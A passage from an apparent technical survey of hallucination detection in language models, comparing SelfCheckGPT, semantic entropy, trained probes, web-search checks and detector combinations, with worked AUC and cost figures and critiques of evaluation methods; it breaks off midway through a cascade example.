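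None of these labels indicates whether a statement is a hallucination, so SelfCheckGPT still counts as a zero-resource detector. Somebody else has already paid for the labels, and users can download the classifier for free. But they are limited by what it can handle, and an English classifier is of little help with a language that has no comparable set of labels.

The judge models GPT-3 and ChatGPT also disagreed on about 18% of the yes-or-no questions they were both asked. Changing the judge can therefore change the scores even when the samples stay the same.

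A user then has to choose the threshold above which a sentence is flagged. The sentence about Leeds, which scored 0.7, is flagged if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8. A score of 0.7 does not mean a 70% chance of error, so the right threshold depends on the model and the subject, and finding it takes some labelled cases. In *FaithSCAN*, which deals with questions about images, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this to argue for training a detector, noting that turning uncertainty scores into decisions "still requires carefully chosen thresholds". Their detector also needs labels, which come from another model's verdicts, partly checked by hand.

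Measuring a detector's error rate takes more labels than choosing its threshold, and the number grows as models improve because wrong statements become rarer. If a detector catches about 70% of wrong statements, its developer needs roughly 125 wrong statements to measure that share to within eight percentage points. Raters would find that many by checking about 170 statements in text like GPT-3's biographies, but they would have to check about 2,500 if only 5% of statements were wrong. Checking 2,500 would cost around $300 at the 12 cents per claim that Min and colleagues paid for ChatGPT's biographies, and nearly $19,000 at the $7.50 that Niwa and colleagues paid for harder material. A trained detector needs these test labels as well as training labels, so SelfCheckGPT saves the larger expense. However, a team still has to pay for some labels to find out how many errors its detector misses.

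### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

SelfCheckGPT has become a standard baseline for new detectors. In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) reran it with 20 samples and two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the original GPT-3 passages, the prompting variant had an AUC-PR of 92 with Llama and 90 with Qwen, close to the 2023 result. On three sets of short factual questions, it scored between 54 and 86.

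The lowest score, 54, was for Llama on WebQA. Gupta and colleagues don't give the chance level for that model, but three Phi-3 models of similar size hallucinated on 46% to 50% of the WebQA questions. If Llama hallucinated about as often, SelfCheckGPT did little better than guessing there.

Their own method, ConFactCheck, asks about individual details instead of sampling the whole answer again. It turns each name, date and number into a question and checks whether a model gives the same detail in reply. It should therefore not penalize a true detail that the model would often leave out of a biography. ConFactCheck did worse than the prompting variant on the GPT-3 passages (86 and 85). In the six comparisons on short questions, it did better in three, worse in two and equally well in one. It took 9.5 seconds per question with Llama, compared with 13.4 for the prompting variant and 58.9 for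 the question-answering variant. But one of its steps needs token probabilities, so it can't rely on a closed model alone.

One of ConFactCheck's false alarms shows how the labels in such tests can mislead. Asked which White House office building was once called the State, War, and Navy Building, a model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it was built in 1952. Construction ran from 1871 to 1888, and ConFactCheck flagged the answer because of the wrong date. But the answer was labeled correct because it matched the reference answer, which contains only the building's name, so the flag counted as a mistake.

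Sampling the same prompt also can't reveal an error that disappears only when the question is worded differently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, sort errors by whether any rewording, instruction or sampling setting brings out the right answer. They also separate confident errors from answers in which the model admits doubt, such as "I am not sure but maybe". When they re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucinations, the detectors flagged admitted doubt more often than confident errors. Flagging admitted doubt adds little, because the reader can already see it in the answer. The detector SAC³ samples reworded questions, but it scored below the prompting variant in five of Gupta and colleagues' six comparisons on short questions.

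Many other studies test a variant that needs less compute than the best-performing one. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) adopts the inference variant "to balance detection performance and efficiency", and *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses the n-gram variant. The broadest comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), covers 16 detectors and 17 datasets. It includes the inference and BERTScore variants, with five samples instead of 20. The table gives AUCs averaged over the datasets, where guessing scores 0.5. Perplexity is based on the average token probability of a single answer, and SAPLMA is a probe.

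| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, language inference | 0.625 | 0.622 | 0.679 | 0.696 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 0.593 | 0.604 | 0.693 | 0.719 |
| Perplexity | 0.648 | 0.686 | 0.664 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.757 | 0.733 | 0.745 | 0.784 |

In the 2023 test, the inference variant easily beat the average token probability. Here it lost to perplexity, which needs no extra samples, on three of the four models. With Llama-3.2-3B, checking 100 answers took 441 seconds with the inference variant and 4.5 seconds with perplexity, and nearly all of the difference was time spent generating the samples. SelfCheckGPT's remaining advantage over perplexity is that it works when token probabilities are hidden, as they are for GPT-6 Astra.

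SAPLMA leads on all four models, but Li and colleagues trained it on labelled examples from each dataset, so it was not tested on unfamiliar material. The comparison also disadvantages SelfCheckGPT, because Manakul and colleagues designed it for passages of several sentences, and many of the datasets call for a short answer, a piece of code or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The inference variant did well on TriviaQA's short factual questions, with AUCs of 0.83 to 0.92, but hardly better than guessing on problems that require a mathematical or scientific theorem (0.50 to 0.56).

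Even these scores benefit from labels, because without them a user can't tell whether a high score means more risk or less. Li and colleagues used the test set to decide which way to read a detector's score, and no AUC in their main results falls below 0.5. *HalluScan* (2026) also corrected the direction of scores, after finding that two detectors' scores were reversed on small models' answers. After this correction, agreement among five samples had an AUC of 0.638, below the 0.688 for asking the model to rate its confidence.

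*JointCQ* (2025) attributes the limited reliability of such methods to their use of a model's uncertainty instead of knowledge about the world. If that is right, the weakness should grow as models become more certain of their mistakes. Some of the results from Li and colleagues fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, the inference variant's AUC was 0.92 for Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.72 for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Its average over the five question-answering datasets they tested with both models was 0.76 for the smaller and 0.65 for the larger. The variant did do better with the larger model on two sets of programming tasks, and the two models differ in more than size. But a larger model gets more of the easy questions right, and it may repeat a larger share of its remaining errors in every sample.

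## Semantic entropy and the errors it cannot see

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers to one question differ in meaning, whereas SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence by comparing it with other samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations. These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

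Farquhar and colleagues' definition leaves out errors a model makes consistently because it learned from false data, falsehoods it produces in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. They consider it unhelpful to call all of these hallucinations, and say their method does not guarantee factuality.

### From sampled answers to an entropy

The model answers a question ten times at a temperature of 1.0, and once more at 0.1 to produce the answer that the researchers grade. A second model, GPT-3.5 in the main tests, then groups the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as the same answer to a question about France's capital. The program compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.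 This takes nine comparisons if all ten answers agree and 45 if they all differ.

The semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum covers all the groups. In the discrete version, p(c) is simply the share of the answers in the group, so it works for a model whose token probabilities are hidden. The standard version uses those probabilities, adjusted for the length of each answer. The two performed about equally well.

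If the ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the discrete version gives

−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 1.03 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural. Ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. Ten identical answers have an entropy of 0, whether they are right or wrong.

The score is computed for the question, so every answer to that question gets the same one. If the group of five is correct, flagging an answer from it would be a false alarm, but the same flag would be right for any of the other five answers. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) adapts the method to single claims by sorting 25 samples by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computing the entropy of these three groups. A claim that all 25 samples contradict therefore gets an entropy of 0, the same as one they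 all support, although SelfCheckGPT would give the contradicted claim the worst possible score.

Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement. LLaMA 2 was asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, and it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The grouping model treated these as different meanings, so the method flagged a confabulation even though the answers differed only in precision.

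### Results on short answers

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on 400 questions from each of five collections: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (general knowledge), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google queries) and SVAMP (school maths). They withheld any accompanying passages, because models given the passages made too few errors to study. The models answered each question in one sentence, and the researchers used GPT-4 to check whether the answers matched the reference answers.

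Across the 30 combinations of model and collection, semantic entropy had an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for naive entropy, which also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. P(True) prompts the model to judge whether the main answer is true, given its own sampled answers and up to 20 examples labelled right or wrong. Semantic entropy also did best when the researchers let the models refuse the most uncertain questions and measured accuracy on the rest.

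The supervised method used for comparison, a linear probe on the model's final hidden state, scored lower than semantic entropy, at 0.687. The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different collection, a problem that semantic entropy avoids because it needs no training. Farquhar and colleagues reason that a probe can also detect consistent errors, so its lower score suggests that confabulations make up a large part of models' mistakes. However, the probe could have scored lower because it had too little training data. Each collection supplied only 400 training questions, whereas Obeso and colleagues trained their main probes on about 25,000 answers.

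### Biographies in question form

Longer texts need extra steps, because a rewritten sentence of a biography may cover a different part of the person's life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore turned each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the biography into factual claims.
2. It writes six questions to which the claim could be an answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
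4. A program computes the semantic entropy of the three answers plus the original claim.
5. The claim's score is the average over its six questions.

If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns that question the maximum entropy. It also uses a looser grouping rule, in which two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other.

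The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The researchers checked all 150 claims by hand and found 45 of them wrong. Semantic entropy had a higher AUC than P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. P(True) did slightly better, however, once the system had rejected more than 20% of the claims. With so few errors, chance could move an AUC of about 0.8 by roughly 0.08 in either direction.

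The procedure requires 18 short answers per claim, or more than 600 for a biography with 35 claims. Most of its errors came from badly targeted questions. Obeso and colleagues instead resampled the text at each entity and measured AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.72 on long answers.

### Errors that recur in every sample

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common self-consistent errors are. They call an error self-consistent if the model's answer at temperature zero is wrong and 15 further answers at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. They call all other errors inconsistent.

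This test is strict, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time would pass it only about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). But a temperature of 0.5 produces less varied answers than the 1.0 that Farquhar and colleagues used, which raises the count.

The researchers tested five Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters and four Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion, on TriviaQA and a set of science questions called SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so self-consistent errors made up a growing share of the total. For example, if a small model made 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors per 1,000 questions, and a larger one made 100 of each, the self-consistent share would rise from 25% to 50%. A shift like this could explain why SelfCheckGPT did worse on factual questions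 with a larger Llama model in the comparison by Li and colleagues.

Tan, Sun and colleagues then tested each type of detector on the two kinds of error separately. The table gives AUCs averaged over four models and both collections. They computed P(True) by asking the model about its answer without showing it any samples or labelled examples.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
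|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe trained on the other collection | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same collection | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Among the detectors that need no training, semantic entropy did best on inconsistent errors and worst on self-consistent ones, where it did worse than guessing. If self-consistent errors always have an entropy of 0, a correct answer can only tie with them or look more suspicious, so the AUC cannot exceed 0.5. Token probabilities also did poorly on these errors, as expected if a model assigns high probability to an answer it keeps repeating.

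The overall AUC depends on the mixture of errors. If s is the share that are self-consistent, and the correct answers are similar in both tests, then

overall AUC = s × 0.46 + (1 − s) × 0.88

This gives 0.78 when a quarter of the errors are self-consistent and 0.67 when half are. A detector can therefore appear to get worse from one model to the next even though it detects each kind of error as well as before.

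The probes lost accuracy too, but still did much better than guessing. The gap between 0.46 and 0.75 roughly indicates how much a detector loses by relying on agreement instead of labelled errors, though part of the probes' advantage comes from reading the model's internals. P(True), which needs no labels, reached 0.66, so a model's judgement of its own answer contains some information that repeated sampling does not reveal.

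### Asking a second model

Different models often make different consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen made self-consistent errors. The Llama model is five times as large and should get more answers right, so two equally capable models might share more of these errors.

One way to exploit the difference is to sample answers from both models and see whether they agree. This works with text alone, but takes 10 to 20 more answers for each question. Tan, Sun and colleagues instead ran the first model's answer through a second model once, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the results:

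score = (1 − λ) × first model's probe + λ × second model's probe

They chose the weight λ, between 0 and 1, on separate validation data. As the table shows, the second model raised the AUC on self-consistent errors by about 0.06 when the probes were trained and tested on the same collection, and by 0.08 when they were trained on a different one.

Most of the improvement may come from using a more capable model. On Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, the model's own probe had an AUC of 0.825 for self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised this to 0.845, and adding one with 70 billion instead raised it to 0.879. The larger Llama model's probe scored 0.874 alone, so including the original model added only 0.005. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best λ was 1, which gives the original model no weight.

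Developers who check small models can use a larger one in this way, but customers of a leading commercial model may have no stronger open model to use. The combined probe also needs labelled answers, so it is no longer a zero-resource detector. A second model helps only if it has learned something the first has not. Creo and colleagues, who check text with several specialized models, list obscure statements as a weakness of their method. If two models had learned the same popular misconception, the second would not expose the first's error.

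### Reducing the cost of sampling

Generating ten answers takes up to ten times as much compute as generating one, and grouping them takes more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) estimates semantic entropy with Bayesian statistics and reports the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average, which would mean about six answers instead of ten.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) limited the repeated sampling to training. For each training question, they stored the model's hidden state, drew ten answers and computed their semantic entropy. They then trained a linear probe to predict from the hidden state whether the entropy was high or low. In use, the probe needs only the hidden state from a single answer. Training it requires no reference answers, because the labels record only how much the sampled answers differed in meaning.

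The probes predicted high or low entropy with AUCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and did nearly as well before the model had written any of its answer. An application could therefore refuse a risky question or search for evidence before answering. To check whether the probe responds to a real change in uncertainty, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages.

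Predicting errors is harder than predicting entropy. On tasks seen in training, probes trained on semantic entropy predicted errors about as well as probes trained on correct and incorrect answers, with average AUC differences between −0.02 and +0.03. On tasks left out of training, they scored 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to read from a model's hidden states than correctness because uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on the outside world. A probe trained on right and wrong answers may also learn shortcuts that work in only one dataset.

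The entropy probes can also rely on shortcuts. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers and so tend to have low entropy, and a probe for Llama-2-7B could score well just by recognizing them. Overall, the probes did not match full sampling. They also miss the self-consistent errors that sampling misses, because the training data labels every such error "low entropy".

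Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, avoid both extra samples and hidden states. At each step of an answer, they calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token. They then compare the average and the highest of these values with a reference distribution of token entropies, collected from answers that a judge considers sound:

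score = √(F(average) × F(highest))

F(x) is the share of reference values that are no greater than x. If an answer's average entropy exceeds 70% of the reference values and its highest exceeds 98%, the score is √(0.70 × 0.98), or about 0.83. In a version without labels, the reference includes all the answers, on the assumption that few are wrong. The two versions performed almost identically, which is plausible because F only rescales the two entropies before the formula combines them.

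Villani and colleagues tested their method on ten models and eight collections of questions. They found no statistically significant difference overall between their method and semantic entropy, though their method did better in 72% of the direct comparisons. On GPT-4o-mini's answers, the published figures average 0.68 for their method without labels, 0.62 for discrete semantic entropy and 0.58 for standard semantic entropy. But length-normalized entropy, a much simpler measure computed from a single answer, averaged 0.67, so the reference distribution added very little. In each experiment, the researchers used the same 500 answers to build the reference distribution and to measure performance.

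They state that no test of this kind can work if a model's token entropies look the same whether it is right or wrong, for example because it learned from incorrect data. The method is also weak on answers shorter than about ten tokens, and it needs token probabilities.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) finetunes a model to give more varied answers, to make its uncertainty more visible. It uses finetuning because forcing variety through sampling settings can make the results unstable. *BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other measurements, such as how stable an answer is when the question is reworded. On BEACON's benchmark, semantic entropy alone had an AUC of 0.595, compared with 0.825 for the best run of the combined detector.

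### Scoring rules that favoured some detectors

The AUCs in such tests depend on how researchers decide which answers are wrong. Many studies used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer in the same order. A common rule labels an answer as hallucinated if its score is below 0.3. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". Recall is 1 because the answer contains the whole reference, but precision is 1/6 because only one of its six words matches. The F1 score is therefore 2/7, or about 0.29, and the rule labels a correct answer as a hallucination.

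Long answers are especially likely to fail this rule, and some detectors rate longer answers as more likely to be wrong. One example is a detector that relies on the probability of the whole answer, which is a product of token probabilities and shrinks with every additional token. Such a detector's measured accuracy is inflated because flagging correct answers that the rule wrongly rejected counts as a success.

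*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. On Mistral-7B's answers to NQ-Open questions, the AUC of perplexity fell from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy was more stable. Its average AUC over three datasets fell from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rose slightly for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.751 to 0.760. Under the judge, it had the highest average of the six detectors for both models.

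Three people checked 200 of the Mistral answers. They found that 40% of the answers ROUGE-L had labelled as hallucinated were wrong, compared with 74% of those GPT-4o-mini had labelled as hallucinated. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so both would probably do better on ordinary answers.

Answer length alone is a strong baseline for detecting errors. When the models saw five example answers first, the average length of several sampled answers detected errors with an AUC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. A new detector should therefore have to outperform this baseline.

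Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain when scoring errors matter most. Mistakes unrelated to a detector's scores pull its AUC towards 0.5 but do not favour one method over another. If a is the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken and b the share of "right" labels that are mistaken, the effect is

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

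If 10% of the labels in each group are wrong, a detector with a true AUC of 0.80 would appear to score 0.74. But when both the labeling mistakes and the detector's scores depend on answer length, the ranking of detectors can change. When Santilli and colleagues tested eight methods, answer length was competitive if answers were scored by shared words or embeddings, but came last if language models judged them. The model judges also agreed best with human ratings of 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking a judge against people before using it on a new task, and warn that a model used as both detector and judge may make the same mistakes in both roles.

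This problem barely affects the main results of Farquhar and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to judge sentence-length answers. It affects the short-answer results for semantic entropy probes more, because Kossen and colleagues scored those answers by word overlap.

### Uncertainty without error, and error without uncertainty

Even with perfect labels and unlimited samples, semantic entropy would measure only a model's uncertainty. A model can be uncertain and still right, particularly when a question has several correct answers. If asked repeatedly to name a river in France, a model might answer the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône in different samples, which gives a high entropy even though all the answers are correct. Semantic entropy also misses self-consistent errors, in which a model gives the same wrong answer in most samples and the entropy is therefore low.

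Low entropy can therefore give false reassurance, particularly after a system has removed the uncertain answers. Suppose a model makes 50 inconsistent and 50 self-consistent errors in 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 70% of the inconsistent errors but none of the self-consistent ones. Of the 65 errors left, 50 (77%) are self-consistent. A user who checks one of those 50 by asking the model again will almost certainly get the same wrong answer.

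## Comparing and combining the checks

Checking against Wikipedia can catch an error that a model repeats in every sample, and comparing samples can catch an error about something Wikipedia doesn't cover. The studies described so far don't show how well the checks complement each other, because each used its own questions, models and labels. A few recent studies ran several kinds of check on the same answers.

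### Tests on the same answers

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 detectors that use a model's samples, probabilities or activations with four that search Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered six sets of factual questions. A larger Qwen model labelled the answers using reference answers and evidence, and students who checked 1,602 of the labels agreed with at least 97% of them.

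Neither the detectors that use search nor those that don't were consistently better. The best detector without search beat the best one with search in seven of the 12 combinations of model and question set, though choosing the best of 13 after the test favours the larger group. Averaged over all 12 combinations, length-normalized entropy, which uses the model's token probabilities, had an AUC of 0.69. So did the best search-based detector, a small classifier that reads the retrieved passages. A language model that judges answers from such passages scored 0.65, and semantic entropy scored 0.49. Farquhar and colleagues measured 0.79 for semantic entropy, which is hard to reconcile with this result, so the test may not show every method at its best.

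Detectors that used search made different mistakes from those that didn't. When a detector from one group was wrong, a detector from the other group was right 63% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for another detector from the same group. In one case, the search found nothing about Taylor Momsen, and the judge rejected the correct answer that she played Cindy Lou Who in the 2000 Grinch film. In another, the search found nothing about the composer of the *S.W.A.T.* theme, and the judge accepted two wrong names. The detectors without search failed when a model could phrase a correct answer in many ways. For example, they flagged the correct answer that Foo Fighters formed before Awolnation because the model was uncertain about its wording.

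Su and colleagues used this difference to build a combined check. A language model searches Wikipedia and decides whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or is insufficient. If the evidence is insufficient, the length-normalized entropy is used as the score. The combined check averaged 0.76, well above either part alone, and beat both parts in nine of the 12 combinations, but it did no better than guessing on one set of two-step questions answered by Qwen. It improves accuracy but doesn't save money, because it searches for every answer. It will probably also miss an error when the model is confident in its answer and Wikipedia has no relevant page.

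*SIRIN* (2026) compared detectors on the three tasks in RAGTruth, where the prompt already contains the evidence. Qwen3-4B had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.79 when used as a judge without further training, and 0.92 to 0.94 after finetuning. The best probe on each task scored 0.83 to 0.88. Labelled examples therefore helped a lot, at least on answers like those in the training data. A finetuned ModernBERT encoder scored only 0.62 to 0.80, and its F1 on news summaries was less than half what LettuceDetect achieved with the same kind of encoder, so the details of training can matter as much as the type of detector.

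Some test designs make a fair comparison impossible. If a test supplies one right and one wrong answer to each question, a detector that measures only how much the model's own samples vary gives both answers the same score. Its AUC must then be 0.5, however well it predicts the model's real mistakes. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* attributes the failure of its sampling methods to this kind of mismatch between test and method.

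### Adding web evidence to sampling

Ceccarelli, Raganato and Viviani (2025), in *Knowledge-Grounded Detection of Factual Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, ran the same detectors with and without web evidence. They drew 100 question-answer pairs from each of three collections (FactAlign, FactBench and FELM), with about half the answers labelled factual. One detector was SelfCheckGPT with five samples, and the other was a judge model given one, five or ten labelled examples. With web evidence, the judge also received extracts from a web page, and SelfCheckGPT compared the answer with samples that the model had generated after receiving such extracts.

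The table gives accuracy in percent, first without web evidence and then with it. Guessing scores about 50.

| Detector | FactAlign | FactBench | FELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 59 / 61 | 61 / 60 | 56 / 59 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language inference | 67 / 67 | 64 / 69 | 67 / 71 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompting | 62 / 65 | 57 / 63 | 69 / 68 |
| Judge, one example | 50 / 54 | 62 / 62 | 62 / 63 |
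| Judge, five examples | 57 / 55 | 53 / 64 | 56 / 59 |
| Judge, ten examples | 55 / 59 | 59 / 65 | 59 / 62 |

Web evidence raised accuracy in 13 of the 18 comparisons and lowered it in three, and the average gain was just under three points. Each collection had 100 questions, so chance alone could move any single accuracy figure by nine or ten points. The overall pattern is therefore more informative than any one result.

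Ceccarelli and colleagues blame poor retrieval for the declines. Their program read only the first page that Google returned, and some sites blocked the program. This explanation is plausible, and the failed searches in Su and colleagues' study support it, but Ceccarelli and colleagues did not test whether a better search would increase the gain.

Another limitation was that Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, acted as the judge and wrote all the samples, although other models had written the answers under test. SelfCheckGPT therefore compared one model's answers with another's and could not measure the original model's uncertainty. Using a different model could help it catch errors that the original model repeats, but a small model lacks much of the knowledge needed to confirm a larger model's correct answers.

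### The price of checking 100,000 answers

Suppose a company wants to check 100,000 answers about as long as the biographies in the earlier studies. At the prices those studies reported, it would pay:

- $400,000 for human raters, at the $4 per biography in the FActScore study
- $49,000 for SAFE, at 49 cents per answer
- $6,700 for BAFE, at 6.7 cents per answer
- about $12,000 for a probe, if it buys 25,000 labelled answers at SAFE's price, and very little for each check afterwards

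Obeso and colleagues paid about 70 cents per label, which would make the probe's labels cost $17,500.

In repeated sampling, drawing ten more samples per answer costs about ten times as much as generating the original answers. If the originals cost $1,000, the samples add about $10,000, plus the cost of running a second model to compare them.

These prices come from different years and tasks, so only their orders of magnitude are useful. The checks also produce different kinds of results. SAFE gives a verdict on every relevant claim, while a probe scores only names, dates and other entities.

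The break-even volume is again the fixed cost divided by the difference in cost per check. If each label costs as much as the check that the probe replaces, and running the probe costs almost nothing, the price cancels out and the break-even volume equals the number of labels. The probe therefore becomes cheaper than SAFE after 25,000 answers, whatever SAFE costs. It becomes cheaper than human raters after about 3,100 answers and cheaper than BAFE after about 183,000.

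This calculation assumes that the company can keep using the same probe. If it has to buy 25,000 new labels whenever it changes models, it must reach the break-even volume again each time. With 300,000 answers a year, BAFE would cost about $20,000. A probe would cost about $12,000 if the company kept the same model all year, but $24,500 if it used two models.

If retraining took only 2,000 labels, the number Obeso and colleagues used for their smaller probes, a probe would overtake BAFE after about 15,000 answers. A probe can also learn from another model's labelled answers, so a company may need only enough new labels to test the probe and reset its threshold.

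The next table summarizes the checks, with prices from the studies described in earlier sections.

| Check | What it needs | Fixed cost | Cost per check | Delay | Access to the model | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | Skilled people and a source that covers the claim | Instructions and tests for raters | $4 per biography | About 8 minutes of work per biography | Text | Subtle errors, especially in specialist material |
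| Wikipedia or web search | Evidence that a search can find, and a judge model | Low | 2 to 49 cents per biography | 40 seconds to 29 minutes | Text | False claims that incomplete evidence seems to support |
| Text classifier | The source document and labelled errors | About $44,000 for labels on the scale of RAGTruth, or nothing if published labels suffice | Under $10 per million answers | A fraction of a second | Text | Mistakes in the document itself, and errors unlike those in training |
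| Probe | Labelled answers | $12,000 to $18,000 for 25,000 labels | Almost nothing on its own model | Almost none | Internals of the model, or of an open model that rereads the text | False connections between real entities |
| Repeated sampling | Extra answers and a model to compare them | Low | Usually 10 to 20 extra answers, plus the comparison | Seconds or longer | Text | Errors that recur in every sample |
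| Token probabilities | The probabilities from a single answer | Low | Almost nothing | Almost none | Log-probabilities | Errors the model makes confidently |

### Choosing detectors for a budget

Different detectors make different mistakes, so a developer might run several and combine their scores. *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs* (Valentin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for doing this within a fixed budget. The researchers started with ten detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, P(True) and perplexity. Their method first calibrates each score on labelled answers, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model, then sets the weight of each score.

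To stay within the budget, a program tries every combination of detectors that it can afford and keeps the one with the smallest error on labelled data:

choose the set S that minimizes error(S), subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ B

The sum covers the detectors in S, cᵢ is the number of model calls that detector i needs, and B is the budget. Ten detectors allow only 1,023 combinations, and trying them all took 1.8 seconds.

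On Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA, accepting every answer would have been right 68.9% of the time. The best detector using one model call was right 74.9% of the time, and the best set of detectors for five calls was right 80.1% of the time. SelfCheckGPT also reached 80.1%, but needed ten extra samples. All the detectors together reached 85.9%. In a separate test on the larger Mixtral model's answers, SelfCheckGPT and P(True) together did as well with three calls as SelfCheckGPT alone did with nine. Three calls were not enough to do this for Mistral, so a developer would have to choose the detectors again for each model.

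Valentin and colleagues say the method needs only a small amount of labelled data, but they used 80% of each dataset for calibration, or about 14,000 answers for TriviaQA. They could label these cheaply because a program compared the answers with reference answers. An application without reference answers would have to pay for labels. None of the ten detectors searches for outside evidence, so combining them does little to catch errors the model makes confidently.

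### Routing each question to one detector

Running several detectors on every answer is wasteful if most answers are easy to check. The routing method in *HalluScan* instead picks one detector for each question. A classifier estimates the risk of a hallucination from features such as the question's complexity, the answer's length and whether the answer contains numbers or citations. The method sends the 45% of questions with the lowest risk to detectors that compare samples, and the 20% with the highest risk to a detector that searches for evidence. The other 35% go to a language-inference model, which compares the answer with the evidence supplied.

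The routing method had an AUC of 0.85 and took an average of 9.4 seconds per question. Using the inference model for every question gave an AUC of 0.88 and took 18.5 seconds. Routing therefore roughly halved the time but lowered the AUC by 0.03, although the paper's abstract gives the loss as only 0.1%.

Other figures in the paper cast doubt on even this result. The published shares and times imply an average of about 10.3 seconds, which counts the sampling detectors as almost instantaneous and so leaves out the time needed to generate the samples. The router sends the riskiest questions to the search-based detector, which is worse than the inference model, with an average AUC of only 0.66 and a slightly slower time. The benchmark has 24 questions, with two samples for each. The risk classifier learned from the full benchmark's results, so it may have trained on the questions used to test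 it.

*HalluScan* also introduces a composite score for answer quality, based on factual errors, coherence and invented claims. Its correlation with expert ratings was only 0.41, so it accounts for about 17% of the variation in them. With 24 questions, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost 0 to about 0.7. A developer who used this score to monitor a router would often disagree with the experts about which answers were good.

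### A cascade that misses confident errors

A cascade checks every claim with a cheap detector first and passes only the doubtful ones to more expensive checks. Suppose that, of 100,000 claims, 90,000 are sound, 5,000 are inconsistent errors and 5,000 are self-consistent errors. The error rates below are illustrative assumptions.

1. A program compares several samples from the model. It flags 70% of the inconsistent errors, none of the self-consistent ones and 10% of the sound claims, so 12,500 claims go on to the next stage.
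2. A web search settles 80% of the flagged claims and judges nine out of ten of those correctly. It leaves the remaining 2,500 unsettled.
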